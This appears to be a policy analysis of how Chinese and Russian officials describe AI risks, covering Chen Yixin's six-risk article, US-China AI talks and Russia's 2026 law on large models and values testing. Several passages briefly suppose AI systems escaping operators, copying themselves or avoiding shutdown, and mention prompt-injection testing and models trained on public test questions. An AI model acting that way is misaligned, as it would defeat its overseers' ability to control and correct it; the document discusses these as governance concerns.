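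Guo addressed whether China is dangerous but left open whether AI might escape human control, and nothing in the answer contradicts Xi's speech two months earlier. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, was harsher about Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, calling his proposal to contain China's AI development an "unrealistic delusion". Amodei has supported limits on exports of advanced chips and wants democracies to keep their lead, so this dispute was also about who should hold back.

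In July, Xi had already asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, in the same paragraph as his demand for human control. Chinese officials can therefore accept that AI might become uncontrollable and still reject export controls that Washington justifies partly by AI's dangers. They have an obvious interest in objecting, since the controls hurt Chinese companies, but their objection may still be right and their concern about safety sincere.

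In September 2026 the minister of state security also published an article on AI as a danger to political stability. It focused on how foreign and domestic enemies could use the technology.

Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. According to Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Washington announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to that name, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement, which The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

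Beijing may have used "AI" rather than "superintelligence" to set a broader agenda, or simply to avoid an American slogan. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, the kind of system that researchers most often associate with loss of control, while "AI" also covers chips, weapons and fake videos.

An incident channel would be useful in either case. If software began attacking hospitals in both countries, neither government would know at first whether it was dealing with an accident, a criminal or an AI system that had escaped its operators. A quick explanation could stop one of them from retaliating against the other. The next exchange is due by November, so as of early October 2026 it is too soon to judge whether the channel has changed anything.

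### Concern or diplomacy

Foreign analysts can read these texts as real concern about catastrophe or as language meant mostly for diplomats. There is good evidence of concern among Chinese scientists. In 2024 Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, all of Tsinghua University, joined Bengio, Hinton and other foreign colleagues in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* for *Science*. The paper warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Tsinghua's school of public policy translated the whole paper for Chinese readers, which suggests that the warning was not meant only for foreigners.

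Researchers at Party institutions also discuss disasters. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, asks how China could avoid an AI "Chernobyl". He wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. In his argument, he uses Chernobyl as a model of a technological accident and describes harms that pass to later generations, such as energy use and the breakdown of social ties. The comparison might also suggest a danger to the Party, since some historians think the 1986 reactor accident helped discredit the Soviet government, but Weng does not mention the fall of a government.

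Xi made his most detailed remarks on human control to foreigners, and TC260 wrote its framework to implement an initiative aimed at other governments. These audiences suggest that the statements are diplomacy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the most capable AI systems are American, and Chinese law cannot make an American company install an off switch, so a Chinese leader who was worried about those systems would have to raise the matter abroad.

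What the government pays for, tests and requires by law is more telling than its choice of audience.

Xi's Shanghai speech supports the sceptics on funding. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but offered nothing for research on keeping AI under control. However, a speech about foreign aid is a poor guide to domestic research budgets, and ministries could be funding such work without Xi mentioning it. The commercial incentives are easier to see. People's Daily puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies. Strict limits on advanced systems would cost many of them money.

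Sheehan and Singer judge that China lags behind the United States in testing the most advanced systems, and that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state academy that quoted Xi's initiative, describes defences for AI safety as still exploratory and says that testing has become harder. The second framework calls for a national system of safety assessment, but the compulsory checks before a chatbot's release still concentrate on its output. A test for loss of control would have to check, for example, whether a model tries to copy itself or avoid being switched off.

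The binding rules are the strongest evidence for the sceptics. Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has been the main reason for these rules. The framework that discusses runaway AI is not binding, but TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks only ten days after it released the framework's second version. If the standard keeps intelligence as one of its three factors, regulators will have a basis for treating the most capable systems more strictly.

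Neither reading explains everything. If the language were only for diplomats, TC260 would have had little reason to add circuit breakers and a grading scheme to a document meant mainly for Chinese companies and ministries. If leaders feared a catastrophe as much as they fear forbidden speech, they would probably have made companies test for that risk by now. The evidence fits a sincere concern among experts that leaders have endorsed in words, but that officials rank below economic growth and control of political content when they write rules. Sheehan and Singer similarly find that Beijing still gives more weight to development, but that its technical work may be adding substance to what has been "predominantly symbolic rhetoric on safety".

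A general AI law would be a better test of official concern about loss of human control. According to People's Daily, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 includes faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, after two years in which officials preferred narrow rules. The law would give the concern legal force if it required developers to show that they can shut down their most capable systems, but would favour the sceptics' view if it mostly repeated existing duties on content and labelling.

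## What China's Ministry of State Security says AI threatens

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and protecting Party rule is part of its job. It spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. According to an essay in China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, it also watches domestic dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities, perhaps because Chinese leaders are convinced that outsiders support these groups. Its officers therefore have long practice in looking for foreign involvement in domestic trouble. We should expect them to describe AI as a weapon that enemies use, so a warning from them about AI acting on its own would be more surprising.

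### Warnings since 2023

On 16 November 2023 the ministry posted an article on the messaging app WeChat on resolving the national security challenges of AI. The law firm Akin summarised it in *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ministry listed data theft, cyberattacks, risks to economic and military security, and "other risks". It proposed better laws, global governance and a more modern national security system. Cai, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, quotes the ministry's forecast that AI "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future".

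The ministry had been writing about AI for almost three years when Chen Yixin, the minister, published an article on the subject in September 2026. Some reporters overlooked this earlier writing. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Financial Times report, called Chen's article the ministry's first public statement on AI.

Chen himself had warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare in *Qiushi* earlier in 2023, as Liu Zhen reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. Cai notes that Chen also wrote about AI in an article that September. In August 2025 the ministry warned that false information and invented stories in AI training data could harm development and national security, according to Zou's *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025). In April 2026 Chen described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, again in *Qiushi*,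 according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

Chen's 2026 article is new in its breadth and in putting political security first. Akin and Cai both begin their lists of the 2023 risks with data and don't mention political security, though it may have been among the "other risks". The New York Times, in a report that Infobae published in Spanish, more accurately called the 2026 article the ministry's most comprehensive statement on AI.

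### A minister in another agency's magazine

The article appeared on 13 September 2026 on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine run by the CAC, China's internet regulator. etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, reports that it is also in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. In the English version by David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese political texts, the title calls for a strong "security barrier" for AI and for its orderly development.

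Like Chen's 2024 essay in *Qiushi*, this is a signed article, so it doesn't bind other ministries. But the regulator that approves chatbots published it, which suggests his views are acceptable beyond his own ministry.

Chen summarises Xi's statements on AI in eight points, sets out six risks and ends with remedies. He published one day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and noted that Chen did not mention the American calls. Chen had probably finished writing before Amodei's essay came out, given the magazine's production schedule.

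### The six risks

The last column of the table gives the proposal from the end of Chen's article that seems to fit each risk best, because Chen does not assign a remedy to each risk himself.

| Risk | Threat source | Protected object | Path | Closest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces and people with ulterior motives | Political, institutional and ideological security | Cheap fakes and bots spread rumours and stir up hostility | Party control of the internet and data |
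| Cyberattack | Some countries and organisations | Critical information infrastructure | AI finds software flaws and combines them into attacks | Monitoring, early warning, fixing weaknesses |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users, insecure agent tools | State data, trade secrets, personal information | Automated collection; users enter secrets into foreign products | Security guidance for companies and officials |
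| Monopoly | "Relevant countries", evidently the United States above all | Other countries' ability to innovate; global supply chains | Export controls, industry standards, closed models | Chinese research on chips and software |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, outdated rules | Public order, users' trust, fair treatment | Bias grows and nobody is clearly responsible for decisions | Laws on AI research, development and use |
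| Warfare | Armed forces with better AI (implied) | China's military position (implied) | Better sensing, judgement and targeting | Chinese research on key technologies |

**Political security.** Chen begins by saying that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to the Chinese text of the six risks reprinted by the finance site JRJ. He says Chinese AI services were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). He then warns that enemies use deepfakes, AI-written posts and "smart water armies" (智能水军) to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. "Water army" is Chinese slang for people paid to flood the internet with comments, and in the smart version software does the posting.

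Chen's figures show how many Chinese people use AI, but not how often enemies misuse it. They are also a poor measure of who is exposed to that misuse, since a fake video can reach someone who has never opened a chatbot. He gives no example of a rumour that AI helped to spread or of unrest that followed.

**Cyberattack.** Chen writes that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale. He says some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly, link them into a route through a network and complete complex hacking tasks. Attackers therefore need less skill and money. The week before he published, a small team in California revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of WeChat accounts, according to the New York Times.

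**Espionage and leaks.** Chen accuses foreign agencies of using AI to gather data and build profiles of people. He also blames leaks on Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. The New York Times reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, redirected its users' queries to Claude, including surveillance video linked to the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right, sensitive information went abroad even though the users had chosen a Chinese product.

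Chen also mentions "Lobster" (龙虾), evidently the AI assistant OpenClaw, which became a sensation in China in the first half of 2026. He says it and other open-source agent tools have "structural" problems: they may leak users' information, and an outsider may be able to take control of a device through them.

The fourth risk is **monopoly**, which would leave China and other countries with too little access to AI. Chen complains that leading countries use "national security" as a reason to restrict exports, control industry standards and keep their models closed. Bloomberg likens this to Xi's July objection to stretching the concept of national security. Chen had made a similar complaint a year earlier, when he called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang,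 2025).

**Social governance.** Chen worries about algorithms that nobody can explain, corrupted data that worsens existing prejudice, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. He writes that laws and ethical rules keep falling behind the technology. He does not mainly blame a person or a state for these problems, as he does for every other risk he lists.

**Warfare.** Chen argues that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle. His example is the US-Israeli war against Iran, in which he says AI moved from a supporting role to a key one. He concludes that an army with worse AI will be at a disadvantage, and does not warn in this passage that an automated weapon might ignore an order.

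### Where loss of control might have appeared

None of the six risks is loss of control. The passage on social governance comes closest, because the problem it describes comes partly from the technology. Suppose a city lets software decide which families receive housing aid. The software rejects a family, and no official can explain the decision or say who is responsible for it. Chen describes this kind of problem, but the officials can still overrule the software or switch it off, so they have not lost control of it.

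Two other passages concern threats from people rather than from AI itself, though a quick reader could miss this. Chen writes that cyberattack and defence are becoming "fully automated" and that AI now fights AI. Such systems might well do things their owners did not intend, but Chen attributes the new abilities to countries and organisations that use them on purpose. With Lobster, the user may lose control of a device to another person, not to the AI.

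Chen lists six risks but not the loss of human control over AI, which Party media had already warned about. Two days after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, Xinhua published a commentary about preventing AI from slipping out of control and harming human welfare. On 7 September, six days before Chen's article, Gu Yekai wrote in People's Daily to explain Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse. Gu says that AI has no consciousness of its own and that its risks depend on who uses it, how and for what purpose. He then warns that a horse without reins may turn into a wild one that people can no longer control.

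Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since a bolting horse chooses its own direction. But Gu at least mentions both misuse and escape from human control, and he wants to protect the well-being of all humanity.

Chen also summarizes Xi's views on AI in eight points. In Cowhig's translation, the first three cover AI's strategic importance, the policy for developing it and the values it should serve. In these, Chen calls security a "baseline requirement" and refers to the well-being of humanity but does not mention human control, though the later points may. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, notes that Chen reuses language from the Shanghai speech, in which Xi demanded that AI always remain under human control.

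Such a quotation would show that Chen follows the leader's line, which nobody doubts. It would not present loss of control as a danger to the Party unless Chen also changed what Xi said was at stake. The six risks are better evidence of the ministry's own priorities because Chen had to choose which ones to include.

### "An end to Communist party rule"

Many headlines presented the article as a warning that AI threatens the Party. The strongest claim was in Pakistan, where the subheading of The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) said that AI "could bring an end to Communist party rule". The New York Times described AI as a possible direct threat to the Party's hold on power, and Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* repeated that description in Romania.

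The headlines are right that Chen wants to protect Party rule. He says hostile activity directly threatens political security, and therefore Party rule. Linking this threat to AI is also fair, because he presents all six risks as consequences of AI's development. But he attributes the threat to enemies and does not predict that the Party will fall.

The headlines are less accurate about the source of the danger. In the passage on political security, "hostile forces" and people with "ulterior motives" make the fakes and run the bots, using AI as a tool. Calling AI itself the threat could mislead readers, many of whom in 2026 had just heard prominent people warn about systems that escape their makers. The same shorthand is reasonable when newspapers write that guns threaten public safety, because it doesn't suggest that guns fire themselves. The New York Times and Bloomberg avoid the confusion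 in their articles by distinguishing Chen's concerns from the American debate.

The difference affects what would count as a solution. If researchers discovered how to make every AI system obey its user perfectly, that would remove most of the danger of loss of control but would not reduce the threat Chen describes. It might make that threat worse, since a foreign agency that ordered 10,000 fake videos would be more certain to get them.

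Attributing the danger to "people with ulterior motives" (别有用心之人) also affects whom the state pursues, because the phrase is broad enough to cover a foreign spy or a Chinese citizen who makes an AI video mocking an official. If officials think the danger comes from such people, they can respond with surveillance and arrests. Those measures would be of little use against a danger that came from the AI system itself, and officials would have to examine the system instead.

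A government that fears runaway AI has a reason to want limits on every country's most powerful systems, including its own, while one that mainly fears its enemies' use of AI has a reason to limit their systems and build up its own. Antena 3 notes that Chen did not ask Chinese companies to slow down.

### Party leadership first, then a platform

Chen first wants China to uphold the Party's overall leadership and the principles that "the Party manages the internet" and "the Party manages data" (党管互联网、党管数据), according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. He says this will turn the Party's leadership into effective AI governance. These principles concern networks and information, so they are well suited to stopping rumours but offer no obvious help with a model that does not follow its engineers' instructions, whichever organisation those engineers answer to.

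His second proposal is for departments to cooperate and make AI security part of their work in other fields. The third is a platform for supervising AI security that would monitor risks and give early warning. Chen also wants officials to study where AI is heading, close loopholes promptly and publish regular safety guides for companies and government departments. The reports on the article do not name an agency that would run the platform.

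The platform could become part of the supervision system for AI safety that the Third Plenum had ordered two years earlier. In principle, it could also help with loss of control, because officials would notice a pattern sooner if laboratories had to report every case in which a model tried to copy itself or avoid a shutdown. But someone would still need the authority and technical means to stop such a model, and the reported proposals focus on monitoring, warning and closing loopholes.

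Chen also calls for more research, better laws, public campaigns and international cooperation. The research would cover AI's basic principles, chips, the software frameworks that developers use to build models, and applications. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also wants faster construction of shared data pools and of the "East Data, West Computing" network, which connects data centres in western China with users in the east. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants specific laws for AI research, development, application and oversight. Rules on research could apply to a dangerous system earlier than the CAC's chatbot tests, which come shortly before public release.

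Much of this responds to the risks of AI by developing more Chinese AI. That is sensible if the main danger is depending on a rival or being attacked by one, because Chinese chips and models would reduce both risks. It would be an odd response to a fear that powerful systems might escape control, unless the same programme paid for ways to stop them. Chen's call for research on "basic principles" could include such work, but the items he names are about capacity and supply.

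### Rivalry, and the limits of one minister's view

The New York Times asked two specialists about the article. One of them, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the ministry may be worried about fake videos of Chinese officials or false announcements attributed to Xi. The confusion could spread before anyone corrected it.

Chan's example is plausible, but it involves the leader himself, while Chen's passage on political security names no leader. Even in Chan's example, the threat comes from the person who made the video. Chan also sees the article as a broader warning than earlier ones about particular products. He argues that China needs to move faster and use AI to repair its own weaknesses. The proposals for research and early warning support his call for speed.

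Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks China approaches talks on AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. He also reads the article as a signal to foreign governments and companies, ahead of the talks with Washington, that China will never trade political security or control over its data for a safety agreement.

Much of the text supports the first claim. Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. In the passages on espionage, monopoly and warfare, the danger evidently comes from foreign states or their agencies, and the passage on cyberattack begins with two American models. The hostile forces in the political passage may be foreign or domestic. Near the end, in China Daily's translation, Chen says that "we firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers". Early on, according to Caixin, he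 quotes Xi's instruction to keep a firm hold on the initiative in developing and governing AI.

Some passages count against Gao's reading. The risk to social governance involves no rival, and China could face it even if no other country had AI. Chen also asks for international cooperation, fair rules and the open sharing of results. These calls are standard in Chinese diplomacy and serve China's interest in getting foreign technology, so they weaken Gao's reading only a little.

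The larger problem is treating Chen's view as Beijing's. As a spy chief, Chen sees rivals because finding them is his job. In his Shanghai speech, which has more authority, Xi makes the same complaint about national security but also asks all countries to prevent loss of control. Gao's description fits the ministry well but captures one of the two concerns Xi has expressed.

Chen ranks political security first, as doctrine requires, but the reported passages do not discuss the talks or say what China would refuse to give up in them. The timing, eleven days before the planned meeting between Trump and Xi, may have been deliberate, or it may just reflect when the magazine was ready to publish. Diplomats and academics told the Financial Times that Chinese officials had raised AI safety with American officials and companies in the preceding weeks. They said the Chinese officials had also used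 those conversations to warn Washington against banning Chinese open-source models.

By 25 September the two governments had agreed to hold further talks on AI. This agreement does not refute Gao, since rivals often negotiate about dangerous technology. A better test would be what they agree to exchange. If China shared findings about its own models evading human control, it would be treating at least that danger as a common one. Talks confined to export controls and hacking would instead fit the priorities in Chen's article.

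## Sovereignty and values in Russian AI strategy and law

In July 2026 Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on large AI models. Companies seeking state support under the law must show that their models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". China's regulators make a similar demand of chatbots for the sake of political security. Russian officials have no single equivalent of that concept and divide its concerns among state sovereignty, constitutional order, information security and traditional values.

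### Four concepts and no ruling party

In Russian official usage, sovereignty means roughly that no foreign power can dictate what Russia does. The word now covers much more than borders and armies. Surguladze (2022), in *Идеологическое измерение Стратегии национальной безопасности Российской Федерации*, compares the 2015 and 2021 National Security Strategies and looks for informational, sociocultural and even "value" sovereignty in them.

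The constitutional order is the closest Russian match to what Chinese officials call the security of the political system. KBMK's college lecture *Лекция-1* reprints paragraph 41 of the 2021 strategy, which calls for the police and special services to become better at protecting the foundations of that order. The same clause also calls for them to protect citizens' rights and freedoms.

Information security in Russian doctrine covers computers and networks as well as what people read and believe. A virus in a power station's software and a foreign news story that turns Russians against their government both count as threats to it.

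Russia has had an official list of traditional values since 2022, when Putin issued Decree 809. CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) quotes the list, which includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, justice and historical memory.

None of the four concepts refers to a ruler. Article 13 of Russia's constitution forbids a compulsory state ideology and recognises a multiparty system. It belongs to the chapter on the foundations of the constitutional order, so on paper the special services protect the right of other parties to compete. United Russia, the party that dominates parliament, could lose a fair election without any failure of the constitutional order, whereas the Chinese Communist Party's loss of power would by definition be a failure of political security.

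Russian officials who want to defend the president's position in doctrine therefore have to present that defense as something else, such as resistance to foreign interference. A Russian text can protect the president without mentioning him, but a mention of the state is not necessarily a reference to him.

### Two security documents from before the chatbots

Putin approved the Information Security Doctrine in December 2016, almost three years before Russia had an AI strategy. The doctrine covers information technology in general. It says foreign intelligence services use information to stir up unrest inside Russia and undermine its sovereignty. According to the doctrine, outside influence, above all on young people, erodes traditional values. It also describes Russian industry's dependence on foreign technology as a danger.

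A foreign chatbot would raise all of these worries at once. If a teenager in Kazan asks an American model about the war in Ukraine, the answer comes from foreign technology, reaches a young person and may contradict the state. Officials didn't need a new theory of AI to object to this. Their concern is the content of the answer, and they would blame the people who built or influenced the model.

*On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (President of Russia, 2021) replaced the 2015 strategy in July 2021. It treats AI mainly as something Russia should use and develop. It calls for using AI and quantum computing to improve information security, and lists AI among the technologies that Russian science should advance. The strategy also accuses the United States and its allies, transnational corporations and foreign organisations of attacking traditional values, and warns that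 "Westernisation" could lead Russia to lose its cultural sovereignty.

Less than two months later, Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Security Council, applied similar thinking to AI. He told a military forum that AI technologies were becoming a tool of geopolitical influence, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence becoming tool of geopolitical influence* (2021). Since someone has to wield a tool of influence, the remark concerns what rival states might do with AI.

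### The AI strategy and its amendment

*On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of Russia, 2019) contains the national AI strategy, with goals for 2024 and 2030 meant to make the country a leading AI power. Its principles include safety and technological sovereignty. The safety principle rules out using AI to deliberately harm people or companies, and calls for officials and developers to keep the risk of bad consequences low. Under the sovereignty principle, Russia should rely mainly on AI made at home.

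The strategy comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on universal or "strong" AI, meaning a system that could think, solve many kinds of task and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. The strategy accepts that creating such a system could do harm as well as good, but attributes the harm to the social and technological changes that accompany AI. That description could equally cover mass unemployment or a machine that disobeys people, and the passage does not explain how the harm would happen.

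Putin amended the strategy on 15 February 2024 with Decree 124, which contains about 40 pages of changes. According to TASS, one addition attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". "Unfriendly countries" is the official term for states that have imposed sanctions on Russia. Here the threat is to Russia's ability to develop AI at all, and it comes from foreign governments that refuse to sell it chips.

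The amendment also added definitions, including "strong artificial intelligence", "dataset" and "large generative models", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Defining a technology lets officials regulate it later, but does not amount to a warning about it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* classifies the decree as a design requirement and lists its concerns as human oversight, safety and discrimination.

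Human control therefore has some place in the amended strategy, though probably not much weight. A strategy guides ministries, but it does not specify which systems a company must be able to switch off or who is liable when one causes harm. Those rules needed a statute, which the Ministry of Digital Development tried to write two years later.

### A law that shrank

The ministry published its draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to the law firm KKMP in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The draft was meant as a framework for the whole field. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report that it covered individual rights, intellectual property and the duties of everyone from a model's developer to the business that uses it. Digital Watch's *Russia advances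 draft AI regulation framework* (2026) adds that operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law.

Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised the draft. Kuteynikov and Popovets thought it looked as if several interest groups had each written a part without talking to the others. A presidential council on civil law objected that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

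By June the government had replaced the earlier draft with a much narrower bill, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". The new text has 13 articles, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). The drafters removed the liability rules and a ban on cross-border AI services, and made labels on AI-generated content optional. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July.

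Russia's law on large AI models came into force on 1 September 2026, but its most important parts start later. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) gives 1 March 2027 as the start date for the rules on model categories, developers' duties and labelling. At the start of December 2026, therefore, no company could yet hold either of the statuses the law creates.

### Sovereign, national and trusted models

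The law applies to "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That threshold is low, and Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that it covers fairly small models that run on a company's own machines. The law offers two statuses that a developer may apply for.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
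|---|---|---|
| Owner | Russians or the Russian state hold more than half the votes | Same |
| Development | The Russian developer controls every stage and can repeat the whole process, including training | The Russian developer decides the "essential characteristics", which the government will list |
| Foreign components | No | Yes, under an open-source licence |
| Data centres | In Russia, with Russian owners | Same |
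| Values | The model conforms to Russian law and traditional values | Same |

Under the ownership rule, an individual owner counts only if he or she holds no other citizenship, so a Russian with an Israeli passport could not be the controlling owner of a qualifying company. But foreigners may hold a minority stake, and Denuo expects that joint ventures with foreign partners could qualify.

The drafts included a third category, the "trusted" model, which the final law omits. The March draft would have required trusted models to pass security checks by the federal bodies that deal with information protection and technical intelligence. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the category in May. Thotahewage and Tarasenko describe sovereign and national models as "not the only possible" categories, so the trusted category could return.

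The distinction between sovereign and national models could separate Russia's existing models. GigaChat could plausibly become a sovereign model because Sber, the state-controlled savings bank, claims to train it from scratch, though its engineers modelled the architecture on China's DeepSeek. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. T-Bank and the telephone company MTS also build on Qwen, and all three companies' Qwen-based models could be national at best.

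Even that isn't certain, because Pepeliaev Group gives a model's structure and software as examples of the essential characteristics that a Russian company must decide, and Alibaba decided the structure of Qwen. If the government put structure on its list and applied the rule strictly, most of the industry would not meet it, so the government will presumably choose a looser wording.

### Who tests a model's values

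When parliament passed the law, nobody had settled how to test a chatbot for values such as patriotism. The newspaper Vedomosti described the plan under discussion that August in *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026). Officials wanted industry's help to turn the existing list of values in Decree 809 into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, rather than write a new definition.

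A developer would hand over a description of the model's architecture and filters. A laboratory would grade the model's answers and try "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in the input to make a model break its own rules. One of the newspaper's sources expected the laboratory to then report to a government commission, but another, inside the ministry, said the ministry would make the final decision.

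The Ministry of Digital Development's draft rules of November 2026 name one institution to test AI models for compliance with traditional values: the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which would work at the state's expense. Companies had agreed with officials that several accredited laboratories could do the testing. The independent broadcaster TV Rain found the draft and reported it in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Developers would have to give the institute unlimited access to their models. The institute would compare the models' answers with reference data, partly using other AI models trained as graders. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027, but the government had not adopted them at the time of TV Rain's report.

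Under the draft, the test questions would be public and could change at most once a year. A developer could therefore train a model on the questions it will face, and a certified Russian model may have learned little beyond the approved answers. This is harder to do under China's standard, which calls for companies to update their question banks every month.

The criteria may be a bigger problem. Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects for a software company, told Vedomosti that justice or historical memory cannot be translated directly into technical tasks. Dmitry Galantsev, a lawyer, warned of "selective application" and recommended several competing laboratories and an appeals panel from outside the industry. A single state institute increases that risk, because a company that disagrees with its verdict cannot go to another laboratory.

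The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, and FSTEC, the agency for technical security and export control, are helping the ministry write the rules. They will also check whether models are secure enough for government information systems. This resembles the check the drafts proposed for "trusted" models, so it seems to have been kept even though the category was dropped. Neither Vedomosti nor TV Rain describes the FSB as grading answers about values. Its known role concerns leaks and break-ins, which a security service would look for in any software the state buys.

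### Goals "defined by a person"

Under the law's definition, a large model makes decisions or predictions "based on objectives defined by a person", in Pepeliaev Group's translation. This wording includes an assumption that people control the model's aims, and it does not provide for a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it.

The Russian definition of AI in general includes the ability to improve its own functions independently and to find solutions without a preset algorithm, according to a client note by the law firm Firm.One, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). Researchers who study loss of control worry about self-improvement because a system that changes itself may become something its makers no longer understand, but the definition treats it simply as one of the features that make a program count as AI.

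Developers of sovereign and national models must take safety measures, keep technical documents that let others judge the model's safety, and write operating rules. These rules must cover restrictions on use, updates, and how to take the model out of service. The procedure for taking a model out of service is the closest the law comes to an off switch. It would help against a model that resisted its operators only if someone had checked that the procedure works in that situation, but the law does not specify what the safety measures must include.

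None of the four law firms mentions AI escaping human control in its note on the law. Lawyers leave much out of such notes, but they would probably have mentioned a duty to prove that a model can be shut down, because it would cost their clients money. Firm.One reports that work continues on the safe use of AI systems, so other bills may still cover loss of control.

The table puts the four questions to all four documents.

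| Document | Threat source | Protected object | Path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Doctrine, 2016 | Foreign intelligence services, other outside influence, foreign technology | Sovereignty, stability, traditional values | Propaganda stirs unrest; dependence leaves Russia exposed | Protection of networks, Russian technology |
| National Security Strategy, 2021 | The United States and its allies, foreign companies and organisations | Sovereignty, constitutional order, traditional values | Foreign ideas replace Russian ones | Defence of values and culture; AI as one of the means of information security |
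| AI strategy, 2019 and 2024 | People who misuse AI, sanctioning states, social and technological change | Citizens and companies, Russia's technological independence | Deliberate harm; lost access to technology | Domestic AI, human oversight |
| AI law, 2026 | Dependence on foreign models; models that do not fit Russian values (implied) | Technological independence, traditional values, safety of the individual, society and the state | Foreign models enter sensitive state systems (implied) | Support for Russian models, values test, reserved uses |

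The documents treat the state, but not the president, as something to protect. The AI strategy attributes part of the danger to technological change itself, but it does not describe a machine acting against its operators. The explanatory note to the 2026 law says the law should protect the "individual, society and the state", a standard phrase in Russian security documents that covers much more than the government in power.

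In the armed forces, less human control can be an advantage. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* quotes an unnamed Russian defence industry source who boasted to TASS that new drones guide themselves to a target "without operator participation". Such a drone doesn't need a radio link, so jamming the link no longer stops it. Sokolov is a Ukrainian military analyst and the boast may be inflated, but a commander whose drones keep losing their signal has good reason to want drones that work without one.

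### Industrial policy with a values test

Economic need can explain many of these provisions without any fear of foreign ideas. Russia is short of chips, and its companies depend on models built by others. On this explanation, "sovereign AI" would be an attractive name for the subsidies and protected markets that many governments give to lagging industries.

The shortage is severe. Sokolov reports that a research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, which works with the government, puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The most advanced AI companies use chips made with 3-nanometre technology, while Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production, which dates from 2011, by 2030. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. The machine takes up to 20 Nvidia H200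 accelerators, which are illegal to export to Russia. The company's founder has admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips".

Ostrovsky (2026), in *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, describes a new AI faculty and institute at Moscow State University and a push to train specialists, but concludes that they do little to solve the hardware problem. According to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, the oil company Rosneft, which is close to the Kremlin, said it was technically unfeasible for only Russian companies to develop and train models.

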